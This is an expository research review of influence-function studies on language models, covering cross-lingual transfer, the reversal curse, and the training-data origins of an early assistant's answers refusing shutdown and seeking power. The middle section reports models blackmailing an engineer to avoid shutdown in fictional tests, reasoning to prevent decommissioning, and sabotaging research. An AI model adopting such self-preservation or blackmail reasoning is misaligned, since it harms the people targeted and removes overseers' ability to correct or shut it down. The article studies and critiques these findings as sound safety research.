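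In the model with 810 million parameters, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. The influence grew gradually with model size. Grosse and colleagues published these results as shaded grids without numbers, so it is hard to say how large the increase was.

Anthropic's summary of the study calls this "a particularly striking example of changing generalization patterns", which is a strong claim for a result based on two queries, two languages and ten sequences at a time.

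The choice of sequences also favours the larger models. For the shutdown query, the small model's top sequences share phrases such as "continue existing" with the English query and are otherwise irrelevant. Translating the query removes those phrases, so these sequences would lose their influence even if the small model could carry ideas from one language to another. The shutdown result may therefore partly repeat the earlier finding that influence depends less on exact wording in larger models.

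The water query is a better test, because even the small model's top sequences for simple facts often contain the necessary information. Those sequences still had negligible influence on the Korean and Turkish versions of the query. Scoring one fixed set of sequences with all four models would have made the comparison cleaner.

The test also has no Korean or Turkish training text for comparison. If English text doesn't influence a Korean answer, the model may have learned its Korean answers from Korean text alone, or it may be so bad at Korean that no text in any language about being shut down would help much.

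Grosse and colleagues also did not test whether Korean or Turkish text influences answers in English. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* provides a little evidence about this direction. Among the most influential documents for English factual questions, it found answers in other languages eight times for the 7-billion-parameter model and four times for the 35-billion-parameter one. For the question about the world's tallest mountain, one such document was a Portuguese news story about a 19-year-old American who had climbed Everest.

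They found these documents only when a keyword matched, so they probably missed most cases, and they draw no conclusion from the lower count for the larger model. Their examples are in Portuguese, French and Spanish, which share an alphabet and many names with English. The Portuguese story contains "Everest", "Nepal" and "Tibet", so some of its influence could come from those words rather than from the meaning of the sentence.

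### Does training show the same transfer?

A more direct way to test transfer is to remove a fact from the training text in one language and see whether the model can still recall it from another. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They started with a model trained on English and continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to prevent forgetting. All their models had 572 million parameters.

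They tested 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. For each fact, the model had to give the correct answer a higher probability than each of four plausible alternatives. In the main experiment, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any fact. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of Persian text but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in Persian.

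| Persian training text | All facts | Facts answered correctly in English | Facts answered wrongly in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Full corpus | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Sentences about the subjects removed | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Other sentences removed | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

With the subjects removed, the model did 15.5 points better in Persian on the facts it got right in English than on those it got wrong. Oji and colleagues take this as evidence of limited transfer. The gap could also arise because some facts are easier to guess in any language. They argue against this because the gap was only 3.4 points in the model with no Persian training. That model is a weak control, since a model that can't read Persian has little chance to guess well in it.

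The test is also harsh in that deleting all the sentences about Einstein means the model never sees his name in Persian script, so it has to connect an unfamiliar spelling with the English name. Oji and colleagues tried putting the names back in neutral sentences that contained no information about the facts, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0 per cent. They suggest that the repetitive sentences may have done some harm.

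Transfer depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned the subject. Scores were close to guessing for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions. For subjects with millions, they reached about 50 per cent, still below the 82 per cent scored by a model trained on the full Persian corpus.

These results agree reasonably well with the influence scores for the smallest model, which was a similar size. They don't show whether transfer increases in larger models. Oji and colleagues cite a study by Goldman and colleagues, who found that larger models recall more facts but are not much better at transferring them between languages. That study compared existing models without controlling their training data, so it isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the trend Grosse and colleagues reported.

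*ATLAS* (2025) offers some support for the trend. It trained models on pairs of languages to measure how much each of 30 languages helped or hurt prediction of the others. Languages helped each other more if they shared a script or belonged to the same family. Adding more languages to the training mix made predictions worse, but less so in larger models. However, a model can predict ordinary text well in many languages without transferring particular facts between them.

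Skills may transfer more easily than facts. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studies GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards models for correct answers to reasoning problems. Much of the improvement from training in one language carried over to others, and English was often not the best language to train in. For two of the models, training in Bengali helped most with Chinese. Transfer to Swahili and Telugu was weaker. But the main results come from models that were also rewarded for reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. These models could reuse the same English reasoning across languages, which is much easier than recalling a fact in a language they never saw it in.

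Some facts seem to fail to transfer because of what happens early in training. In controlled experiments, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) traces these failures to models forming a separate representation of a fact for each language. This happens very early and depends on how informative the language of a text is and how easily the model can detect that language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also finds that much of the transfer happens early, although many languages continue to benefit throughout training.

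Influence functions describe only the finished model, so they can't show which texts led the model to connect two languages or keep them separate. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) uses ExPLAIND, a method that follows the training run and divides the loss at each step among the training examples and the model's parameters. The paper uses this method to measure how different types of training data affect a multilingual model's tendency to copy a word or translate it.

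### Reversing the order of a fact

Grosse and colleagues noticed the effect of word order while reading the most influential sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington", where only the name counts as the completion. These sequences all contained both the name and a phrase like "first President of the United States", and the phrase consistently came before the name.

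This could reflect how people usually write about Washington. To test this, Grosse and colleagues wrote their own training sequences and scored them. An influence function can score a text that was never in the corpus, because the formula needs only the text's gradient. They invented two facts so that the model could not already know them: Zorald Pfaff was the first president of a country called Astrobia, and a substance called gleem consists of hydrogenium and oxium.

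For the first fact, the changes had these effects:

- Rewording the sentence preserved its influence, as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last.
- Changing the meaning reduced the influence.
- Removing the name reduced it to nearly zero, about the same as for an irrelevant text.
- Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", reduced it considerably but not to zero.
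- Removing the phrase about the presidency from this reversed sentence made no further difference.

The last comparison shows that the reversed sentence makes "Zorald Pfaff" more likely only because it contains that unusual name. Its information about who was president of Astrobia has no effect. The results for gleem followed the same pattern.

The effect also appears in translation. One query is an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. Most of its 100 most influential sequences also contain English text followed by a Mandarin translation. When Grosse and colleagues swapped the two languages in these sequences, the influence fell "by at least an order of magnitude".

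The example printed in the paper shows a smaller drop. In the largest model, a text with each English sentence before its Mandarin translation scores 0.116, and the same text with each Mandarin sentence first scores 0.030, about a fourfold drop. However, the Mandarin sentences alone score 0.020, so most of the 0.030 has nothing to do with translation. Subtracting 0.020 from both scores leaves 0.096 and 0.010, close to a tenfold drop.

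Selection may exaggerate the drop for the set as a whole. Grosse and colleagues chose the sequences because they scored highly in their original order, so almost any change would probably lower their scores. The invented facts don't have this problem because the researchers wrote those sentences themselves.

### A possible mechanism

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from how a transformer's layers handle different stages of processing. When the model reads "The first President of the United States was", its lower layers process these words and pass the result to the upper layers, which then have to predict the exact words "George Washington". Learning this sentence therefore connects a representation of the office in the lower layers with a representation of the name in the upper ones.

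If the training text is "George Washington was the first President of the United States", the lower layers instead represent the name, and the upper layers predict the office. Different layers have different weights, so an update that teaches the model to recognise "George Washington" in the lower layers doesn't directly teach it to produce the name in the upper ones.

This also explains why influence can pass between languages but not between word orders. The topic can come before the answer in both an English text and a Korean query, so the same layers serve the same function in each. If those layers represent the topic similarly in both languages, an update from the English text will also affect the model's output on the Korean query.

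The explanation is plausible, but the scores don't test it directly. Comparing the influence of the two orders layer by layer would be a useful check.

### The reversal curse

A month after the influence study, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the same problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about fictional people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always appeared with the name first, and others always with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers then asked about the facts in both orders. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

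| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model might give the wrong answer even if training had made the right one slightly more likely, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same training set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three for each of four model sizes. In 11 of the runs, the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one.

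This second test is very close to what influence scores measure, which is an estimated change in log-probability. The random name serves the same purpose as the sentence that mentions Zorald Pfaff without his office. Both comparisons account for the model having seen the name in training, and in both, the reversed fact adds nothing.

Berglund and colleagues tried adding other facts that appeared in both orders, using a larger dataset, and changing the training settings, but none of this helped. A model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can easily infer that B is A, so the failure affects only what it learns through training.

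They also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and the model may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

A model's failure to infer a reversed statement is informative only if the reversal is logically valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, a whale is a mammal, but not every mammal is a whale. The tests above avoid this problem because each description of a fictional person applies to only one individual, and Astrobia had only one first president.

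### When models overcome it

Models can learn both directions if training requires them to predict both. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. With the same amount of computation as ordinary training, these models did far better on reversed questions. They also explain that a larger corpus doesn't solve the problem by itself, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order however much text there is.

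*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses models trained on controlled data to separate two possible causes of reversal failures. A model might not learn that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of", or it might learn this but be limited by its training to predict text from left to right. The experiments point to the second cause. When the training data contained both orders, the models became almost equally accurate in both directions.

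According to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), a model can answer reversed questions only if training makes it predict the entity it will later have to name, and it appears to store the two directions as separate entries. If so, the training methods that improve results on reversed questions avoid the problem by teaching each fact twice, rather than teaching one fact the model can use both ways. This fits the mechanism that Grosse and colleagues proposed, in which reading a name and producing it rely on different weights.

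### Could the method itself produce the effect?

Grosse and colleagues warn that a model might learn to generalise across word orders through nonlinear processes during training. Influence estimates would miss these processes because they are made around the model's final weights.

Another reason for caution is that EK-FAC ignores the curvature that links layers. With the full curvature matrix, a gradient in the lower layers would also change weights in the upper layers. These extra changes would mainly compensate for those in the lower layers, keeping the model's other outputs as they were, so they seem unlikely to teach it the reversed fact. But the experiments on word order don't rule out that possibility.

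A very simple model shows that the effect can occur without any approximation. Suppose a model predicts each token only from the one before it, and its weight $W_{ji}$ is the score for token $j$ after token $i$. Let $\mathbf{e}_i$ be a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{p}_i$ the model's predicted probabilities after token $i$. The training text is "$a\,b$" and the query asks for $a$ after $b$. The two gradients are

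$$\nabla_{\mathbf{W}}\mathcal{L}(a\,b)=(\mathbf{p}_a-\mathbf{e}_b)\,\mathbf{e}_a^\top,\qquad \nabla_{\mathbf{W}}\log p(a\mid b)=(\mathbf{e}_a-\mathbf{p}_b)\,\mathbf{e}_b^\top.$$

The first gradient is non-zero only in column $a$ of the matrix and the second only in column $b$, so their inner product is zero. Including the exact curvature matrix doesn't change this, because it has no entries linking the two columns. Every training step on "$a\,b$" changes only column $a$, so the true effect is zero however long training lasts, and the influence function is correct to give zero.

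*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer. If the training data contains facts in only one order and the training problem has a single optimal solution, the trained model gives the correct answer to a reversed question the same score as every wrong answer. This result describes the model at the end of training, so it doesn't depend on a local approximation.

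Experiments with real models support the same conclusion. Berglund and colleagues trained on each fact many times, far more than an infinitesimal change, and still found no transfer. Their models were already pretrained, so this doesn't rule out that a model could learn to reverse facts during pretraining. But they also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found the same complete failure to reverse facts.

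The local approximation alone is therefore unlikely to produce the word-order effect, but it does limit what we can infer from a score about a different training corpus. An influence near zero means that adding one reversed sentence would hardly help this particular model. The same sentence might have a different influence on a model trained on a corpus with many more facts in both orders.

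## Where did answers about not wanting to be shut down come from?

An early version of Anthropic's AI assistant sometimes talked like a dangerous AI from a novel, often adding that what it had just written was unrealistic or unethical. Grosse and colleagues took three of these answers and searched for the training texts that had influenced them. For their largest model, the top texts included science fiction and articles about the risks of AI, and they concluded that the assistant was imitating its training text. Later experiments changed the training text and confirmed that training on writing about AI affects how models respond in such situations. But these experiments don't show that science fiction caused the original answers, and the behaviour could be harmful even if it was imitation.

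### The three answers

In the shutdown query, the assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, saying it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue for as long as possible.

In the paperclips query, the user asks for a plan to make a large number of paperclips and suggests thinking "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent". The assistant proposes to acquire resources, build a huge automated factory, defend it against attempts to shut down production, and continue until the resources run out. The plan closely follows a well-known thought experiment, discussed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about an AI that pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else.

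The prompt in the superintelligent query is just "What are your goals?" The assistant replies that it wants to become superintelligent, acquire as many resources as possible, and defend itself against threats from humans. Unlike the paperclips prompt, which more or less calls for this kind of role-play, this prompt is a plain question about goals.

### The texts with the highest scores

For the shutdown query, the most influential text in the 52-billion-parameter model is a scene with HAL, the ship's computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and its sequels. HAL says it enjoys working with human beings, is sorry the crew cannot stay, and wants to know why. One of the crew thinks HAL is lonely. The second most influential text describes a man dying of thirst in a desert, too weak to crawl away from a snake. Grosse and colleagues call this a striking example of abstract generalisation, because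 the assistant's refusal seems to draw on a human's survival instinct.

The full top ten is more mixed than these two examples suggest:

- Four texts feature a talking machine. Besides HAL, there is a list of replies for a chatbot, a digital assistant that freezes its owner's bank cards for his own good, and a machine network that answers questions from internet users.
- One is a story in which aliens consider whether to let humans "continue existing".
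- One is the desert story.
- One argues that the state cannot make anyone donate bone marrow, or continue a pregnancy, without their consent.
- Three have no obvious connection to the query. In these, geometric shapes discuss a one-dimensional world, a blogger attacks a US intelligence report, and a car dealer loses 40,000 dollars on a truck.

None of the ten passages contains an AI that refuses to be switched off. The chatbot's replies are closer to the opposite, since they include "I have no fear" and a statement that it cannot yet feel hate. Shared wording still seems to matter in the large model. The alien story contains "continue existing" and the blog post contains "the continuation of", and both phrases appear in the assistant's answer.

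Grosse and colleagues describe the training texts ranked as most influential for the large model's answer to this query as mostly science fiction about humanlike AIs, often with some desire for self-preservation. At most half of the top ten texts fit that description.

As with other complex queries, the top ten texts for the 810-million-parameter model share little with the query beyond words or short phrases. One says that an Israeli governing coalition has "no right to continue existing", another explains how jobs must change to continue existing, and a third describes arsenic existing underground in Bangladesh.

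The other two queries show a similar contrast. For the paperclip query, the small model's top text is the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. The large model's top five include an essay on a computer game in which the player is a paperclip-making AI, an explanation of why an AI with almost any goal would try to gain power, and a text suggesting that a self-aware machine might hide its abilities until it could protect itself. The remaining two are Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation and an interview about abolishing suffering. These two resemble writing about AI risk more in style and readership than in subject.

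For the superintelligent query, the text shown for the small model is a jumble about hacking *Minecraft* servers. It includes advice to gather resources, survive and defend yourself against hostile players, which is very close to the assistant's wording. The text shown for the large model is an article about a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot would have a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is turned off.

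The large model's scores are small. The text about self-aware machines scores 0.075 for the paperclips query, and the coffee article scores 0.088 for the superintelligent query. One more copy of the coffee article would make the whole answer only about 9 per cent more likely. If the effects added up, it would take about 26 texts with the same score as the coffee article to make the answer ten times as likely. The corresponding scores in the small model are 0.910 for the repeated "paper" and 0.229 for the *Minecraft* text. Grosse and colleagues give no scores for the individual shutdown texts.

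### The argument for imitation

Grosse and colleagues consider a range of explanations for this kind of role-play. At one extreme, the model might be stitching phrases together without regard to their meaning. At the other, it might be simulating a character in great psychological detail, or working out a plan to achieve the character's goals. In between, it may have learned how certain kinds of agent tend to behave without understanding why.

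They argue for imitation in four steps:

1. As with the assistant's other answers, they found no near-identical sentences in the training data. This counts against simple stitching.
2. Many of the influential texts portray or describe AIs that behave in similar ways.
3. If the answers came from planning, texts about complex plans would probably rank highly, but they saw none.
4. Imitation at an abstract level explains all of this, so Occam's razor gives no reason to assume that the model was planning as well.

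They describe this as only "weak evidence" against planning, because a model could have learned to plan from a very large number of texts, with no single one ranking among the most influential.

This makes the third step the weakest. The check with famous quotations showed that influence functions can detect copying, but there was no similar check for planning, so we don't know what the scores would look like if a model really were planning. The work on Cohere's models found that explanations of how to calculate a slope rank highly for slope questions, so influence functions can detect a general method when training texts explain it explicitly. But few texts explicitly explain how to plan. A model might learn to plan from novels, business advice, chess commentary and thousands of other sources.

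The second step also has a problem, because the coffee article says that an AI might resist being switched off and explains why resisting would help with almost any goal. A model could learn both the behaviour and the reasoning from it. The article might therefore rank highly whether the model was repeating a familiar idea or applying the argument to its own situation. For these two queries, texts about AI risk fit both explanations.

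The scores also measure a text's influence on the words of the answer, not on the decision to refuse. A text about switching off an AI could make words such as "existence" and "shut down" more likely in any answer to the question, even one that consents to being shut down. A fourth query suggests that this is a real concern. In it, a user proposes that the assistant's "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" take turns getting their way, and the assistant calls this a terrible idea. The highest-scoring text for the largest model is an article about designing AI agents that avoid doing damage, and two of the next five are also about AI. Writing about AI risk can therefore influence a cautious answer as well as an alarming one.

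A better test would be to write two similarly worded answers, one refusing shutdown and one consenting to it, and use the difference between their log-probabilities as the behaviour $f$. The influence of texts that only make the topic more likely would then largely cancel out. With EK-FAC already fitted, this would need only a new query gradient and another scan of the training data.

The scanned models were smaller than the assistant and had not been fine-tuned, so Grosse and colleagues say their results concern how a response became part of the model's "initial repertoire", not why the assistant gave it rather than another. The scores cover only the MLP layers, and the text about self-aware machines that they display for the paperclips query ranked only fourth.

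The scores are therefore reasonable evidence of where the themes and some of the wording came from. To find out why a model gives such answers, researchers need to change the training data and see whether the answers change.

### Removing and adding text about AI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a possible cause called self-fulfilling misalignment. Models are trained on many discussions and stories about AIs that escape human control, so they may learn to predict that AIs behave this way and then do the same.

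In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. The other two models were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. AIs behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

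The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The bad option always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 questions, the synthetic documents described similar situations, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effects would carry over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any fine-tuning.

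| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the bad option less common on both sets of questions. This is the most direct support for the imitation account, because it shows that ordinary writing about AI makes a model more likely to choose that option. But the filter removed neutral and technical writing as well as frightening stories, so the result doesn't show which kinds of writing mattered.

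Adding thousands of documents about badly behaved AIs for each question had surprisingly little effect. The model chose the bad option 51 per cent of the time, up from 45, and the rate on held-out questions did not change. A model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, as would one that always picked the first answer, because the researchers averaged over both orders. The rise could therefore mean that the model had become less sure which option to choose, rather than that it had learned to prefer the bad one.

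The documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Models can evidently learn how an AI assistant should act from descriptions of other AIs. Because these documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative, the model may have learned a general rule for recognising the good option rather than just copying a particular character.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning, on about two million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one whose training included documents about well-behaved AIs. Even the model whose training included documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary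 one. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may correct a behaviour more easily if the earlier training included a lot of it, but they also report that other ways of adding such documents did cause lasting harm.

The gap between 34 and 9 per cent might be smaller in a commercial model. The safety examples in the fine-tuning data were mostly about refusing harmful requests, whereas the test covered deception, power-seeking and similar risks. A developer who trained directly against those risks might remove much of the gap.

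Adding documents only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit. This is encouraging for influence functions, which would miss the effect of stories that mattered only early in training.

### Stories about AIs that behave well

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a more serious version of the shutdown answer. In fictional tests, an AI with access to tools such as email can act unethically to protect itself or reach its goal. In one test, it learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

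Claude's later training may have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or it may have failed to cover this kind of situation. The researchers favour the second explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They think that in very different situations, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and responded as an AI in such a story would.

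In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. The weights were the same, so the model was apparently playing a different character. But it still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the behaviour.

The researchers also changed the training data. They generated 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations. A base model trained on these stories and then on ordinary chats misbehaved substantially less than one trained only on the chats. A larger dataset, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller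 model, the benefits of the constitution documents also persisted through further training by reinforcement learning.

These results show that even stories about quite different situations can change how a model acts when facing shutdown, but not that other stories caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues think the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they added good stories rather than removing bad ones, and good examples might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. The first comparison also lacked a model trained on stories without AIs, so some of the benefit could come from stories about thoughtful characters of any kind. Some later stories deliberately showed good "mental health", such as staying calm in difficult conversations, and the researchers are not sure which features of the stories matter.

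Another experiment suggests that the model learns more than how to act in a particular scene. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more data to about 1 per cent. A much smaller dataset, in which users faced the ethical dilemmas and the AI advised them, produced the same improvement. If the model mainly imitated behaviour in similar scenes, the first set of examples should have worked much better.

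Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *Model Spec Midtraining* when they trained models on documents about how the model should behave before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. The documents seem to affect how a model interprets the later examples.

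### How much depends on pretraining?

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. It argues that later training in how to behave, and later training that rewards solving problems, both matter much more. As evidence, it points out that Claude 4 mostly acts like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, not like the Terminator.

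This is a good objection to the idea that science fiction determines a model's character, but it is less convincing against the claim that models fall back on what they have read when later training doesn't cover a situation. Claude 4 could be a helpful assistant in nearly all conversations and still blackmail someone in an unfamiliar test, which is what Kutasov and colleagues believe happened.

They have weaker evidence against the possibility that rewards for solving problems encouraged the behaviour. Models kept improving during reinforcement learning, which they took as a sign that later training was not the cause. But the runs they describe used tasks chosen to teach harmlessness. Training on difficult coding or business tasks could still teach a model to overcome obstacles, including people who want to shut it down.

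The benefits of such training may also be narrow. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is much less optimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*, published seven months earlier. The earlier study also showed signs of this problem. Training on scenarios close to the tests improved results on those tests but not on broader audits, and even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what it believed and what Claude believed.

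Poor generalisation also complicates the imitation account. If a model had learned one general idea of how AIs behave, changing that idea should change its behaviour almost everywhere. When a change has only narrow effects, this suggests that the model has learned many patterns and follows different ones in different situations.

### Would the model act on such an answer?

The 2023 queries can't show whether the assistant would have resisted being shut down. It could write that it refused, but it had no way to act on that refusal in the conversation. A model might also agree to be shut down and then try to prevent it.

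A model that imitates an AI in a story may imitate its actions as well as its words, so imitation doesn't imply that such answers are just talk. In the blackmail tests, playing the part means sending the threatening email. If the email account were real, the engineer would receive the threat whether or not the model understood it as fiction.

Imitation and planning can also occur together. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that reasoned it had to prevent its decommissioning because, once decommissioned, it could no longer serve its goal. This is the same argument as in the article about the coffee robot. The model may have learned the argument from texts like that one and then used it to choose an action.

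Influence functions could help investigate this, because an AI agent's actions are also text. A researcher could use the command that sends the email as the completion and compare the training texts that most influence it with those that most influence a command that leaves the engineer alone. None of these studies did this. The question now extends beyond fictional tests, since Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems.

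## Can the method explain behaviour learned in fine-tuning?

Grosse and colleagues scored the assistant's answers with models that had only been pretrained, so their scores leave out fine-tuning, the stage in which the assistant learned how to respond to users. Influence functions are badly suited to fine-tuning because they use only the final weights and ignore the starting weights and the optimiser. Both strongly affect the result, because fine-tuning fits billions of parameters to a few thousand or a few million examples.

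Newer methods account for the pretrained weights or the training run. They often predict the effects of training data much better, but the most accurate one requires several training runs per query.

### Why the final weights are not enough

Suppose a model has two weights, its output on the only fine-tuning example is $\theta_1+3\theta_2$, and the correct output is 10. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent moves the second three times as far as the first and ends at (1, 3). Adam rescales each weight's steps, so it moves both by about the same amount and ends near (2.5, 2.5). If pretraining had left the weights at (5, 0) instead, gradient descent would end at (5.5, 1.5). All three pairs of weights fit the example perfectly, and the loss has the same curvature at each, but any behaviour that depends on $\theta_1$ alone will differ between them.

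The influence formula also gives this example a score of zero for every behaviour, because a model that fits an example exactly has no gradient on it. Yet without the example, the weights would not have changed from their starting values. Real fine-tuning seldom fits its data this well, but an example that the model has learned thoroughly still has a small gradient, so the problem remains in a milder form.

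Training in two stages adds another difficulty. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that pooling the data from both stages amounts to assuming that the final weights are optimal for both. In practice, the second stage makes a model forget some of what it learned in the first.

### Carrying influence back to the pretraining text

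One solution is to apply the influence formula twice. A pretraining text changes the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pt}}$, and that change carries through to the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. Bao and colleagues link the two by assuming that fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{ft}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ft}}$ is the average loss on the fine-tuning data and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights stay near their starting point. Differentiating the optimality condition gives the influence of a pretraining text $z$ on a behaviour $f$ of the fine-tuned model:

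$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top(\mathbf{H}_{\text{ft}}+\alpha\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{H}_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_{\text{pt}}).$$

(The paper leaves out the factor $\alpha$, which scales every score equally without affecting the ranking.) The two rightmost terms are the usual shift in the pretrained weights. The remaining matrix determines how much of that shift survives fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, the surviving fraction is $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.0001$, this is 1 per cent if the curvature is 0.01 and 99 per cent if it is 0.000001. Fine-tuning therefore overwrites the shift in high-curvature directions and leaves it almost unchanged in low-curvature ones. In practice, EK-FAC replaces both Hessians, so the researcher must fit it once for each stage.

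Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and the researchers added it afterwards to make the calculation possible. They defend it by measuring how far fine-tuning moved two models, BLOOMZ-560m and dolly-v2-3b, from their pretrained weights. The distance was at most 8 per cent of the size of those weights, and the penalty would have added only 0.0184 to BLOOMZ's final loss of 1.6132. The weights stayed fairly close, but the formula also requires them to be at the minimum of the penalised loss, which a small penalty doesn't imply.

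The main test used questions such as where a person was born, and the method had to find the sentences that state each fact in a collection drawn from summaries of encyclopedia articles. With damping of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, the two-stage formula found them more reliably than the ordinary influence function, a keyword search or a gradient dot product. With damping of $10^{-4}$, both influence functions did little better than the dot product. Even the best result was far from perfect. The test also shares a weakness with all fact-tracing benchmarks, because the model may not have learned a fact from the sentences that state it.

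In one case study, dolly-v2-3b answered "China" when asked where fortune cookies come from. The most influential Wikipedia article said that the cookies are not a tradition in China and that bakers in Kyoto made something very similar in the 19th century. The article is on topic, but it contradicts the answer it supposedly supports.

### Approximating the training run

A more general approach is unrolled differentiation, which gets the derivative of the final weights by applying the chain rule to every training step. If example $z_m$ appears once, at step $k$ of $T$, in a batch of $B$ examples, and the learning rate (step size) is $\eta$, its contribution is

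$$-\frac{\eta}{B}\,(\mathbf{I}-\eta\mathbf{H}_{T-1})\cdots(\mathbf{I}-\eta\mathbf{H}_{k+1})\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta_k).$$

The change made at step $k$ is carried forward through every later step. Calculating this directly means storing the weights from all the steps in between. Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had done the exact calculation for a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

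Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. The long product then collapses into two simple functions. For a segment of $K$ steps, the average gradient in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is multiplied by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

and every later segment multiplies the result by its own $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. The table shows the values for segments of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

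| Curvature | Factor for the gradient | Share left after one more segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 99% |

The last column describes forgetting, in which later training erases an example's effect where the loss curves sharply but not where it is flat, much as in the two-stage formula.

The middle column quantifies the earlier comparison between damping and a limited number of training steps. Adding $\lambda=1/(\eta K)=0.1$ to the curvature gives factors of 0.91, 5 and 9.9, which are close to SOURCE's. An ordinary damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and the right amount of damping depends on how long training lasted.

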